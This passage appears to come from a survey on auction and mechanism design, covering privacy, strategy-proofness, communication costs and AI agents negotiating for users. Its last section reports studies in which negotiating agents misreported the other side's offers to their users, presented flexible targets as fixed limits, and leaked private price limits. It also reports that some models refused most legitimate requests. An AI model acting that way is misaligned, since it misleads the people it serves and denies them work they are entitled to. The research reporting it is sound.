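The last two rows assume that the airline talks to each passenger privately and does not show who is still in. Gao and Tang (2025) point out in *Private From Whom?* that the rising price is then better for privacy, because the seller learns less and the bidders learn nothing more. They also prove that no other way of asking the questions improves on it for both sides at once, so a seller who wants to learn even less has to let the bidders learn more.

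Gao and Tang discuss a variant that shows why. The airline first raises the price with only Nora and Omar taking part. When Omar leaves at $7, it asks Pia whether the seat is worth more than $7 to her, and she says no. The airline no longer finds out that her value is $4, but Pia can work out from the question that the price had reached $7 before anyone asked her.

### Questions that carry other people's answers

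When a question reveals what others have said, people can respond to that information as well as to the question. Suppose the airline still uses the second-price rule but asks Nora first, tells Omar her answer and then asks him. When Omar hears "$10", he knows he can't get the seat at a price he would accept. He can answer "$9" out of spite, and it costs him nothing. If Nora expects him to name a dollar less than she does, she should say "$8" and pay $7 instead of $9. With sealed bids, Omar could not have tied his figure to hers, so she would have had no reason to lie.

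If Omar instead answers "$7" whatever he hears, Nora cannot do better than to answer honestly. Asking in steps weakens the guarantee from dominant-strategy to ex post incentive compatibility. Honesty is still best for each person whatever the others want, but only if the others are honest too.

Gao and Tang prove that this weaker guarantee holds however the questions are broken up, provided that honesty was a dominant strategy in the sealed version and the designer rules out every series of answers that no honest person would give. For example, a careless designer might ask Nora whether the seat is worth more than $8 and, after a "yes", ask whether it is worth more than $6. She might then get a lower price by answering "no". If the designer never asks the second question, every possible series of answers is one that some honest person would give. A liar can then only imitate someone with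 a different value, and if everyone else is honest, that achieves no more than the same lie in a sealed bid.

Rules that make honesty best only on average are less reliable when people can learn about others' answers before giving their own. In Myerson's repaired trading scheme, for example, the seller has a reason to lie as soon as he hears that the buyer is eager.

A designer can keep the stronger guarantee by having people answer before they can learn anything. In *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, Haupt and Hitzig (2021) describe a version in which participants put the answer to each possible question in a separate tamper-evident envelope. The designer opens only the envelopes it needs and returns the rest. Participants have the same incentives as with a single sealed report, but the designer learns only what is in the opened envelopes. However, people must answer questions that the designer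 may never need, which loses much of the saving in effort from asking in steps. This is less of a problem for software that already has its user's limit and can fill in the answers itself.

### Honesty that people can recognise

A mechanism can reward honesty without participants realising it. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2015) proposes a stricter test. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a person could first depart from honesty, the worst result they could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best they could get by departing.

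Sealed second-price bids fail this test. If Nora bids $11, she might win the seat for $3, whereas if she bids $10, she might not win at all. To see that $11 is no better, she has to compare the bids case by case and notice that whenever $11 wins at $3, $10 would too. Li proves that a strategy passes the test exactly when someone could recognise it as dominant without such case-by-case reasoning.

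The rising price passes the test. When the price is $6, Nora gains nothing by leaving, and she can't lose by staying until it reaches $10. Once it reaches $10, she can't gain by staying, so she should leave. An ordinary price tag passes for the same reason, since a shopper only has to compare the price with what the item is worth to them.

Li tested the idea at Ohio State University with 144 people in groups of four. Half the groups bid for money prizes in ten sealed second-price auctions and half in ten rising-price auctions. Each person knew what the prize was worth to them, so Li could calculate the price that honest bidding would have produced. The groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3.

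| | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar version, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar version, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large, since the winner of a standard auction could expect to earn only about $4 if everyone bid honestly. Bidders in the sealed version improved with practice, but even in the later rounds they made bigger errors than complete beginners did with a rising price.

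The difference also appeared in a task without bidding. Four people divided four cash prizes of different values in a random order of priority. When they submitted rankings in advance, 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest rankings. When they took turns picking from the remaining prizes, only 7% did. With prizes 12 times as large and a single round, the figures were 40% and 8%. People almost certainly knew that they preferred $1.25 to $1, so the mistakes must have come from misunderstanding the rules or trying to game them.

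The auctions differed in more than Li's test, however. People in the rising-price version watched the price climb and could see how many others were still bidding. When people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock play them out, they also learn to bid much closer to their values, although this format fails the test. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing how the auction works. An agent that bids for its user could provide some of this by replaying a few auctions before it asks for a limit. (Language models also bid more accurately with a rising price, according to Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*.)

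Some useful rules have no version that passes this test. When each person either gets something or does not, Li shows that every mechanism that passes is essentially a clock auction, though the price may move differently for different people. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) corrects how the theorem treats an unusual case. When three or more people swap things they own, a procedure called top trading cycles makes honesty a dominant strategy, but no version of it passes. Suppose three people want to swap holiday flats. If the first to answer honestly names their favourite, they may end up keeping their own flat because the other two swap with each other. Naming their second choice instead might have got them that flat. The procedure fails the test even though this lie could succeed only if the others wanted something different.

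When people bid on bundles, making honesty the obviously best strategy can mean accepting a worse division of the goods. Li cites research showing that if the goods are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, there is always an obviously strategy-proof mechanism that achieves at least half of the highest possible expected value.

### Stopping early and limiting what a lie can gain

An auctioneer can ask fewer questions if it accepts that a lie might sometimes bring a small gain. Suppose the airline asks each passenger only which of four ranges their value falls in: $0–3, $3–6, $6–9 or $9–12. This takes two yes-or-no questions per person. The passenger in the highest range wins, ties go to whoever booked first, and the winner pays the bottom of the highest range that anyone else reported. Nora is in the top range and Omar is in the next one, so she gets the seat for $6.

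Now suppose the seat is worth only $8 to Nora. She and Omar are then in the same range, and if he booked first, he gets the seat even though she values it $1 more. Nora could claim to be in the top range, win and pay $6, for a gain of $2. No lie could gain her more than $3. To win a seat she would have lost by answering honestly, she has to beat someone in her own range or a higher one, so she pays at least the bottom of her own range. Asking about narrower ranges would lower this limit.

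Nathanaël Hyafil and Craig Boutilier developed general mechanisms of this kind in papers from 2006 and 2007. They applied minimax regret, the rule that Boutilier and others had used to question a single user, to groups whose members might lie. As with a single user, the questions stop once the largest possible regret is small enough.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves argument shows why stopping early also limits the gain from lying. A participant's gain equals the total value minus an amount they cannot influence. If others are honest and the chosen outcome is always within $3 of the best total, a participant can gain at most $3 more by lying than by being honest. This assumes that the auctioneer knows the payments exactly. If it doesn't, the possible gain from lying is larger, so it may have to ask more questions to work out the payments even after it has found a good outcome.

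A small limit may be enough in practice, because a liar rarely knows when lying will help. In the example, Nora gains by claiming the top range only if nobody else is in it. If someone else is, and she booked first, she pays $9 for a seat worth $8. This uncertainty protects less well against software that bids in thousands of similar auctions and can learn which lies usually work.

### How little a seller can learn

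Stopping at the right moment can also protect people's privacy. In a rising-price auction, the seller never finds out how much more the winner would have paid. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, who studied clock auctions for radio spectrum, call this unconditional winner privacy. Gao and Tang quote their reasons for valuing it. Winners worry less about others misusing the information, and bidders who find it hard to work out their exact limit are more willing to take part. Nora, for instance, never has to decide whether the seat is worth $9 or $12 to her. A government selling licences also avoids publishing how good a deal the winners got. After a spectrum auction in New Zealand revealed that one winner would have paid far more than it did, the public criticised the government.

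Haupt and Hitzig want to protect losers as well as winners. They call a mechanism contextually private if the designer can distinguish between two values a person might place on something only when those values would lead to different outcomes, given what everyone else wants. The rising price is not contextually private, because the airline learns that the seat is worth $4 to Pia, although the outcome would have been the same if it were worth $3.

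Haupt and Hitzig prove that with three or more bidders, nobody can carry out the second-price rule in a contextually private way by questioning one person at a time. To see why, suppose the airline knows that Nora's value is $10 and that Omar's and Pia's are each either $4 or $7. The price depends on them as follows:

| | Pia's value is $4 | Pia's value is $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's value is $4 | $4 | $7 |
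| Omar's value is $7 | $7 | $7 |

The airline has to ask one of them first. If it asks Omar first and Pia's value is $7, the price is $7 whatever he says, so the airline did not need his answer. If it asks Pia first, her answer can turn out to be unnecessary in the same way. The airline cannot know in advance whose answer it won't need.

The first-price rule, under which winners pay their own bid, can meet the standard. The airline starts high and lowers the price until someone claims the seat, so it learns only that the losers had not yet claimed it. But honest answers are then no longer safe. Nora would gain nothing by claiming the seat at $10, so she would wait for a lower price and have to guess how long Omar would wait. Haupt and Hitzig show that no other rule meets the standard if the seat must go to whoever values it most and the price depends only on one position in the ranking of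 bids, such as the highest or third-highest.

They solve this by letting the seller count people without identifying them. The airline could ask whether exactly one person is willing to pay more than $4, then repeat the question for $5, $6 and $7. The answer is no until $7, so the airline announces a price of $7 and invites the one person willing to pay more to come forward. It never learns that Pia's value is $4 or that Omar set the price. This works as long as the top two values are different and everyone trusts the system that does the counting.

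### What happens outside the rules

Li notes that results about honesty assume that the mechanism covers everything that happens between the participants, which rules out side deals such as one bidder paying another afterwards. If bidders can make such deals, they can collude even when the price rises gradually. Nora could offer Omar $2 to leave early. The price would then stop at $4, when Pia leaves. Nora would gain $4 after paying Omar, instead of $3, and Omar would gain $2 instead of nothing.

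Li proves that, without such payments, no group in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can make every member better off by lying together. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism lacks this protection. In the auction for two seats, Omar and Pia lose to the couple if everyone is honest. If they each claim that a seat is worth $12, they win both. Omar then seems to take nothing from the others, because without him either the couple or Pia would have had $12 worth of seats, and with him Pia still has $12 worth. The same is true of Pia, so neither pays anything, and the airline loses the $11 it would have got from the couple.

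Sellers can also break the rules. In a sealed second-price auction, the airline could see Nora's bid of $10, invent a rival bid of $9.99 and charge her $9.99 without her being able to tell. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, call a mechanism credible if the seller does best by following the rules, even when no single bidder would notice a departure. They consider revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' values are independent and come from the same known distribution. The rising-price auction is the only one of these that is credible and makes honesty a dominant strategy.

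A rising price protects Nora because the airline does not know her limit. It could pretend that Omar was still in and raise the price past $7, but she might leave. Suppose the airline thinks her value is equally likely to be anywhere from $7 to $12. If it went on to $8, she would accept four times in five, so it would earn $6.40 on average instead of a certain $7. This protection depends on the starting price. Suppose the airline initially believed that values were evenly spread from $0 to $12. If the auction started near zero and Omar left at $4, going on to $6 would earn $4.50 on average instead of $4. The airline would maximise its revenue by starting at $6, and from there it would gain nothing on average by pretending.

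Even if Nora suspects that some of her rivals are invented, she should stay until $10 and then leave. Li shows that in any obviously strategy-proof mechanism, honesty remains best for each person even if the seller cheats in ways that person could never detect. With sealed bids, a bidder who expects the seller to invent a rival bid just below their own should bid less.

Protecting losing bidders' privacy in an auction makes it easier for the seller to cheat. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, give an example with three bidders who value the item at $100, $10 and $1. If the seller asks about high values first and works downwards, it can stop at $10 and never learn the lowest value. But it then knows that the winner's value is $100, and can charge that much by claiming that a rival also said yes at $100. Starting with a low price and raising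 it makes this fraud harder but reveals the $1 value.

Nakamura and Okamoto prove that this conflict is unavoidable with at least three bidders and three possible values. If the seller must never learn how far losing values lie below the price, its only useful opening question is whether a bidder's value is the highest possible. Any other question might distinguish between two low values when the difference turns out not to affect the result. A bidder who says yes reveals their exact value before anyone knows the price, so the seller can overcharge them whenever the honest price would have been lower. The proof assumes that bidders see only their own messages and results. Publishing all the bids would expose the fraud, but it would also reveal the losers' values.

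Finally, sellers can reuse answers. Suppose the airline auctions a similar seat next week with a starting price of $4, and Omar is the only bidder, so he would gain $3. If the airline remembers that he stayed until $7 last time, it can start at $7 instead, and he gains nothing. He would have lost nothing by leaving the first auction at $4, because Nora was going to win anyway. Honesty was therefore his best strategy in each auction separately, but not in the two together. This is the ratchet effect again, and it can affect losers even when the seller follows the rules of every auction. Nora is better protected, since the airline knows only that she would pay more than $7.

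Haupt and Hitzig cite a 2022 court complaint in which Texas and other states alleged that Google encouraged advertisers to bid their true values and then used those bids to set a minimum price for each advertiser in later auctions. Haupt and Hitzig suggest that advertisers could bid anonymously and identify themselves only when they win, so that Google could not link a losing bid to the company that made it. Advertisers would have to believe that their bids were anonymous, and they may be hard to convince. In a survey that Haupt and Hitzig cite, only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's statement that it encrypts their messages end to end.

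## Budgeting for the extra communication that honesty requires

An airline that wants to give a seat to the passenger who values it most only has to find out who that is. If it also wants to charge that passenger the second-highest value, it has to find out how much the runner-up would have paid. In *The communication cost of selfishness*, Fadel and Segal (2009) asked how much communication such requirements can add when people are honest only if it benefits them, compared with the $c$ bits that honest people would need to settle the same outcome.

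Suppose the seat is worth $1, $2, $3 or $4 to Nora and anything from $0 to $5 to Omar. If both are honest, Nora can report her value in two bits, and Omar can say in one more whether his is higher. But the airline then knows too little about Omar to keep Nora honest. It can't let her price depend on her own report, because she would pick the winning report with the lowest price, so it has to charge her the same price whenever she wins. If that price is $2.50 or less, and the seat is worth $3 to her and $3.50 to Omar, she will claim $4 and win. If the price is more than $2.50, and the seat is worth $2 to her and $1.50 to Omar, she will claim $1 to avoid winning.

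Fadel and Segal show that no three-bit procedure makes honesty ex post incentive compatible here, but five bits are enough. Nora reports her value in two bits, and Omar uses three to say which two whole-dollar amounts his value lies between.

### Where the extra bits come from

Under ex post incentive compatibility, the extra bits all go into working out payments. Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, use a formula of Myerson's for cases where a single number $r$ describes how much someone wants something. If $w(r)$ is how much they get when they report $r$, they should pay

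$$P(r) = r\,w(r) - \int_0^r w(z)\,dz.$$

Suppose the seat is worth $10 to Nora and $7 to Omar, as in the earlier auction. Then $w$ is 0 if Nora reports less than $7 and 1 if she reports more, so she pays $10 − $3 = $7. The outcome depends only on $w$ at her report of $10, but her payment also depends on $w$ at every lower report.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker guarantee, under which honesty is best on average, given what each person believes about the others. Payments then require no extra communication, but the designer may have to hide information from people, which can take many more bits. In Fadel and Segal's example, a manager wants one of, say, 1,024 results, and only an expert knows which of 1,024 actions produces each result. With an honest expert, the manager names the result in 10 bits and the expert names the action in another 10. A selfish expert who hears the goal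 first will name whichever action they like best, and the manager finds out too late to adjust the payment.

The expert has no reason to lie if they must list which action produces each result before they hear the goal. All goals are equally likely, so every list they could give leads to the same chances of each action. But sending this list takes about 8,770 bits. Fadel and Segal prove a lower bound which implies that any method that keeps the expert honest needs more than 400 bits.

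### A one-bit outcome with a longer price

The used-car example in the same paper shows most simply how much extra communication payments require. Suppose Sam's car is worth a whole number of thousands of dollars to him, from $1,000 to $8,000, and only he knows the amount. The car is worth $1,000 more to Tess than to Sam if she is a mechanic, and $1,000 less if she isn't. She should get the car only if she is a mechanic, so she can settle the outcome by sending one bit.

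To keep Tess honest, her price must be within $1,000 of the car's value to Sam. If it were higher, a mechanic would deny being one, and if it were lower, anyone else would claim to be one. Suppose Tess pays nothing if she doesn't get the car. A price of $2,000 then works when the car is worth $1,000 to $3,000 to Sam, $5,000 works for $4,000 to $6,000, and $8,000 works for $7,000 and $8,000. Sam needs two bits to indicate one of these three prices, so the outcome takes one bit and the outcome and price together take three. (Tess pays a third party. If Sam received the money, he would exaggerate.)

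With 1,024 possible values, again $1,000 apart, the outcome still takes one bit, but there must be at least 342 prices, so Sam needs nine bits, for a total of ten. The gap can grow without limit because Tess's value depends on something only Sam knows. When people know their own values, a one-bit outcome never needs a second bit, because it amounts to asking one person a yes-or-no question, and the designer can attach a fixed price to each answer.

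### How large the gap can become

Fadel and Segal prove that when people know their own values, a $c$-bit procedure needs at most $2^c - 1$ bits once it must also reward honesty. A procedure that asks at most $c$ yes-or-no questions in a row has at most $2^c - 1$ different questions across all its branches. The designer can ask everyone at once how they would answer each of these, so nobody can react to anyone else's answers. The replies contain enough information to set payments that reward honesty, if any such payments exist. The limit is seven bits for the three-bit seat procedure and more than a million for a 20-bit procedure.

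This limit applies to the worst case. On average, the gap can grow indefinitely, even for a single seat. Suppose Nora's and Omar's values are whole dollars from $0 to $1,023, written as ten binary digits. They both announce their first digit, which shows whether their value is at least $512, then their second, and so on until their digits differ. Each round has a 50% chance of settling who gets the seat, so they use about four bits on average. The loser can then announce their remaining digits to set the price, which raises the average to 12 bits. If values come in steps of about a tenth of a cent, they have 20 digits, and the average is still about four bits to find the winner but 22 to set the price as well.

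Fadel and Segal prove that the average grows without limit for any ex post incentive compatible method, but their lower bound is weak, exceeding four bits only when values have more than 258 digits. In the worst case, the payment adds no communication to this procedure, because Nora and Omar have already announced every digit.

Fadel and Segal did not know whether any rule came close to the exponential limit for ex post incentive compatibility. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, in *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, found rules where the communication required rises by a factor of about the number of participants, provided that losers pay nothing. Dobzinski and Ron and, independently, Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, later found an exponential gap.

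In the second of these papers, Bob has a secret string of, say, 1,000 binary digits, and there are 1,001 possible outcomes. Alice cares about two neighbouring outcomes, $i$ and $i+1$, and the choice between them depends on her preferences and on Bob's $i$th digit. She can describe her preferences in 12 bits, and Bob can settle the outcome with one more. But to keep Alice honest, the prices of the two outcomes must differ by about $2^i$ if the digit is 1 and by almost nothing if it is 0, so the difference between the first and last prices encodes Bob's whole string. Any ex post incentive compatible procedure therefore takes at least 500 bits.

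Some of these prices are around $2^{1000}$, far more than all the money in the world. With two people, the gap can be exponential only if prices have a huge number of digits. This is because once both know the outcome, each can work out what the other should pay, so the extra communication is at most the number of bits needed to write down two prices. If both people's values are whole numbers of cents below $10,000, Fadel and Segal's version of this bound gives at most 42 extra bits.

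With three people, a price that takes few bits to write down can still take many bits to find. In Dobzinski and Ron's construction, roughly, Ines's report picks out one of 1,000 days, and she gets slightly more of something if two colleagues are both free that day. Finding the outcome takes 12 bits, ten from Ines to name the day and one from each colleague to say whether they are free. But by Myerson's formula, the price she pays depends on how many earlier days both colleagues were free. Once the outcome is known, at most 2,002 prices are possible, so 11 bits are enough to write the price down. To find it, however, the colleagues have to compare their calendars, which takes a number of bits proportional to the number of days.

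### The price of a stronger guarantee

Ex post incentive compatibility does not protect against spiteful answers like Omar's in the earlier auction. Making honesty a dominant strategy does, but Rubinstein and colleagues prove that this can again increase the required communication exponentially.

Suppose Rosa and Tom are dividing two boxes of 20 goods each, and each person takes ten goods from each box. In each box, Rosa values one particular set of ten at $4, the other ten at $1, and any other selection at nothing. There are 92,378 ways to split a box in half, and for each split Tom values one half at $5 and the other at nothing. To get the highest total value, Rosa can name the split she cares about in each box, without revealing which half she prefers, and Tom can then choose his half. This procedure takes 36 bits of communication and is ex post incentive compatible without payments.

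But Tom might plan to leave Rosa the $1 half of each box if she names both splits honestly, and the $4 half of the first box if she lies about the second. She would then get $2 by being honest and $4 by lying, so honesty is not a dominant strategy, even though Tom has no reason to behave like this. Tom could rule out such plans by stating his preference for every split before he hears from Rosa, but that takes 184,756 bits. The proof implies that any dominant-strategy procedure without payments takes at least 4,600 bits. A slightly modified example extends the exponential gap to procedures with payments.

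*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) shows that when people bid on bundles, accepting a slightly worse division of the goods often fails to avoid the extra communication that honesty requires. This includes the relatively easy case of gross substitutes, such as rival flights. In that case, an ex post incentive compatible auction can find the best division with a number of bits that grows like a power of the number of goods, but Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák had already shown that no dominant-strategy auction can do the same.

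Qiu proves that deterministic dominant-strategy auctions can't guarantee even a fixed share of the best value with that much communication. If there are $m$ goods and the auction may use $2^\gamma$ bits, the best division can be worth at least order $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$ times as much as the auction's. This bound grows slowly, doubling only when there are 128 times as many goods at the same $\gamma$. For general preferences, the factor is of order $m/\gamma$, which a known auction achieves, so the number of bits needed to guarantee any fixed share of the value grows exponentially with the number of goods.

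These results assume many bidders, no payments to bidders, and that no honest bidder loses by taking part. Auctions that make random choices can do much better with many bidders. With two bidders, even these auctions cannot guarantee 99.99% of the best value without exponential communication. Qiu describes one that guarantees about 62% with a manageable amount of communication when extra goods add less and less value.

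### When honesty costs little

The largest increases in communication come from rules that researchers designed to be difficult, and many ordinary decisions don't require such large increases. Babaioff and colleagues show that a single-item auction with payments that encourage honest bidding takes at most three times as many bits as finding the winner. The auctioneer finds the winner, repeats the procedure without them to find the runner-up, and asks the runner-up for their value. Deciding whether a bridge is worth its cost to the people who would use it also takes about three times as many bits with payments as without.

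Fadel and Segal suggest that, for any efficient decision, everyone state what the chosen outcome is worth to them and receive the sum of the values the others state. With three passengers and values in whole cents below $10,000, this adds at most 60 bits of communication. The payments can be expensive, though. If Nora gets a seat worth $10 to her, the airline has to pay Omar and Pia $10 each. Babaioff and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many settings.

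Honesty can require much more communication even when the auction divides the items efficiently. Dobzinski and Ron describe an auction of identical items in which finding the best division takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of items, but finding payments that give bidders a reason to be honest takes a number proportional to the number of items. Asking people to state their values would not help, because the values in this auction have an enormous number of digits.

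Random payments avoid much of the extra communication. To charge Nora for the $10 seat, the airline could draw a number between $0 and $10 and check whether she would have won with that bid. She pays nothing if she would have won, which happens 30% of the time, and $10 otherwise. Her average payment is $7, exactly as in the second-price auction. Dobzinski and Ron show that this approach takes at most $(n+1)c$ bits for $n$ people, which is four times the original number for three passengers. It works when one number describes each person's preferences, and also when any mixture of two possible sets of preferences is itself possible. Somebody other than Nora must draw the number, and she must care only about her average payment. A passenger who can't afford an occasional $10 bill would not accept these random payments. If each person simply wins or loses, fixed payments also keep communication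 manageable, since the number of bits grows at most like $n c^2$.

Approximate honesty can also require less communication. In the auction with binary digits, if the airline accepts that a lie might gain someone up to $8, it needs only the first seven digits of the loser's value to set the price.

| Steps in which values can differ | Winner only | Winner and exact price | Winner and price to within $8 |
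|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 bits | 12 bits | 9 bits |
| About a tenth of a cent | 4 bits | 22 bits | 9 bits |

These are averages. With the approximate price, the amount of communication no longer depends on how finely people can distinguish values. However, *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2021) shows that approximation does not always help. In its setting, a seller tries to earn as much as possible from one buyer, who needs only one of $n$ items. If the buyer is honest, the best sale takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of $n$. Even approximate Bayesian incentive compatibility can require a number proportional to $n$, although the buyer's values have only a few digits.

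### Choosing what to give up

If the planned questions can't secure both an exact outcome and a strong guarantee of honesty, the designer has to relax one of them or ask more questions. We can compare these options directly using the seat that is worth $1 to $4 to Nora and $0 to $5 to Omar. Suppose all their possible values are equally likely.

| What the designer accepts | Procedure | Bits | Average value of the seat to whoever gets it |
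|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | Nora and Omar report separately, as in the five-bit procedure | 5 | $3.25 |
| A weaker guarantee | Nora reports her value and pays half of it if she wins; Omar can take the seat by paying her stated value | 3 | $3.25 |
| A less exact outcome | The airline offers Nora the seat for $2.50 and gives it to Omar if she refuses | 1 | $3.00 |

Under the three-bit procedure, honesty is Nora's best choice only on average over Omar's possible values. If she values the seat at $3 and finds out that Omar values it at $3.50, she can claim $4, win and pay $2. The designer also needs to know how likely each of Omar's possible values is, because half of Nora's report is the right price only if those values are equally likely.

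The one-bit offer is the best trade-off here. It achieves 92% of the possible value, and Nora can easily see that she should accept only if the seat is worth more than $2.50 to her. The airline needs a reasonable idea of how much people value the seat to set the price, but a small error would do little harm.

For bundles, Qiu's result means that accepting a less exact outcome may not reduce communication enough if honesty must remain a dominant strategy. When the goods are substitutes, the designer would usually do better to settle for ex post incentive compatibility, which allows an exact outcome with a manageable amount of communication. That is reasonable if participants can't see one another's answers or have no reason to act out of spite. If they can see the answers and might act out of spite, the designer should consider a randomised auction before asking everyone for exponentially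 long reports.

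## Applying the results to AI agents that buy and negotiate for users

Which of these guarantees a flight-booking agent needs depends on whom it is dealing with. It takes answers from its user, makes offers to an airline, and runs on the servers of a company with its own reasons for offering the service.

| Relationship | Do interests conflict? | Results that apply |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Not if the agent is loyal | What an answer is worth, how many questions a decision takes, and how often people misjudge or misstate their own wishes |
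| Agent and seller | Yes, over the price | Which rules make honesty safe, and what each offer gives away |
| User and the company that runs the agent | It depends on how the company makes money | What happens when a platform sells data, and how people behave when a record can count against them |

### Loyal agents and their users

Users have no reason to lie to an agent that works only for them, but they can instruct it badly. To measure how much this matters, Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. They could test both in unlimited simulated negotiations, and their bonus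 rose with the amount their agents won.

Everyone therefore had the same simple goal, and no one had an unstated wish like that of the traveller in Ellis and Huang's example, who forgot to rule out a long layover. The results still varied at least as much as when people did the bargaining themselves. The text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation. Measured personal traits explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about these traits. Some people would therefore regularly get worse prices than others, even if their agents were equally loyal.

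Instructions on how to bargain mattered less in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let copies of its model Claude trade their belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and with what negotiating style. The agents then made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone. People who had asked for hard bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. They did not pay less for what they bought.

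The two results are compatible if an agent gains more from a price or a complete strategy than from advice about tone. Participants in the car experiment wrote complete strategies, while the employees mostly gave prices and a few remarks about tone. A company that makes agents could narrow the gap between users by supplying the strategy and asking each user only for what they alone know.

A short interview can also miss a decisive fact. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but it did not know he had no use for a second one, and nobody asked him before the deal went through.

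Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what consulting the user adds by running 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, such as negotiating the price of a bicycle. In one version, the agent had a full written description of what its user wanted and nobody to consult. In the other, it had to learn this from a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who gave guidance at the start, answered questions during the negotiation and approved the final deal.

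| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout, compared with a written description |
|---|---|
| Opening guidance, answers throughout and approval | +13.7% |
| Opening guidance, then only neutral replies | +7.0% |
| Only neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

These figures favour asking, but mainly because agents with a user to consult bargained harder, not because the questions uncovered preferences that the description had missed. These agents made five offers on average instead of about three, and usually conceded less each time. The gain was largest, at about 36%, in a basic game where the two sides agreed on a price for one good, though similar games about a bicycle and a used car brought gains of only 12% and 1%. It was close to zero in two games where both sides could gain by exchanging items they valued differently, where a better understanding of the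 user should help most. A real user might also give worse advice than GPT-5.6 Terra, which is itself a capable negotiator.

Consulting a user also created new errors. In 14.3% of the negotiations with a fully involved user, the agent gave that user false or unsupported information at least once. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These errors were usually misreports of the other side's offers. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said that. Agents also presented flexible wishes as fixed demands more often, in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. One user described a figure as a strong target and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

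None of this behaviour brought better deals, so a conflict of interest does not explain it. Pan and colleagues found that agents still gave false reports to the user in 8.6% of negotiations when the user gave only neutral replies. The users in these tests could not see what the agents said to each other. If an agent quoted the seller's latest message word for word when consulting its user, the user could easily spot most of these errors.

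### What an agent gives away to a seller

A seller who learns the user's limit can charge almost that much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how well 13 models keep such information private. (Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents handle bill negotiations and other phone disputes.) Each agent received a briefing with private facts and limits, then dealt with someone who probed, flattered or rushed it. In one example, a woman asking $15,000 for her car would accept $12,000 but tells her agent to keep that private. If a buyer asks for her lowest price and the agent answers "$12,000", it is being disloyal.

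An agent could pass any test of secrecy by refusing everything, so some cases checked whether it would carry out legitimate requests, such as summarising its own user's notes. Nine models failed fewer than 20% of the tests overall. Three others failed more than half, mostly because they refused too much. The difference persisted in test cases that the researchers wrote later:

| Share of new test conversations in which the agent... | Models that refused selectively | Models that refused broadly |
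|---|---|---|
| revealed a fact it should have withheld | 18% | 1% |
| revealed a private limit, such as a lowest price | 9% | 0% |
| refused a legitimate request | 9% | 82% |

The risk in a price negotiation is probably higher than 9%, because many of the test conversations were about other kinds of failure. Li and Shi also tried detailed loyalty instructions and additional training, but each reduced one type of error and increased the other.

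An agent can also reveal a limit through its sequence of offers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), another test of personal agents, checks for leaks in messages and documents, and cites separate work on leaks through offers. Suppose the airline wants $200 extra for the direct flight and the user would pay up to $180. The agent offers $60, then halves the remaining distance to $180 each time, offering $120 and then $150. An airline that recognises that each increase is half the previous one can calculate that the offers are heading for $180, and hold out for a price just below it.

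*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found something similar in simulated bargaining between suppliers and buyers with private information. When the buyer's agent made the first offer, the offer already differed by type of buyer, mainly in quantity. The suppliers' agents do not seem to have exploited this, since the median price was the same for both types, but an airline could build an agent that would exploit it.

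The safest method is to base offers on public information, such as rival fares, and use the user's limit only to decide whether to accept. A designer can test whether the offers reveal the limit by running the same negotiation many times with a limit of $130 and many times with a limit of $300. As long as the airline's price stays below $130, the agent's offers should follow the same pattern in both sets of runs.

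### Bidding honestly when it is safe

An agent has less reason to hide the user's limit if the airline sells the seat through an auction that rewards honest bidding. In a second-price or rising-price auction, the agent can use the user's full limit as its maximum bid, provided that the airline follows the rules and does not reuse the bid later. The agent still has to recognise that this is safe.

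Zhu and colleagues tested this with four models from 2024 and 2025. Three bidders competed for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each of them. The models either submitted sealed second-price bids or decided whether to stay in each time the price rose. The table gives the average difference between their bids and the item's value to them.

| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
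| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

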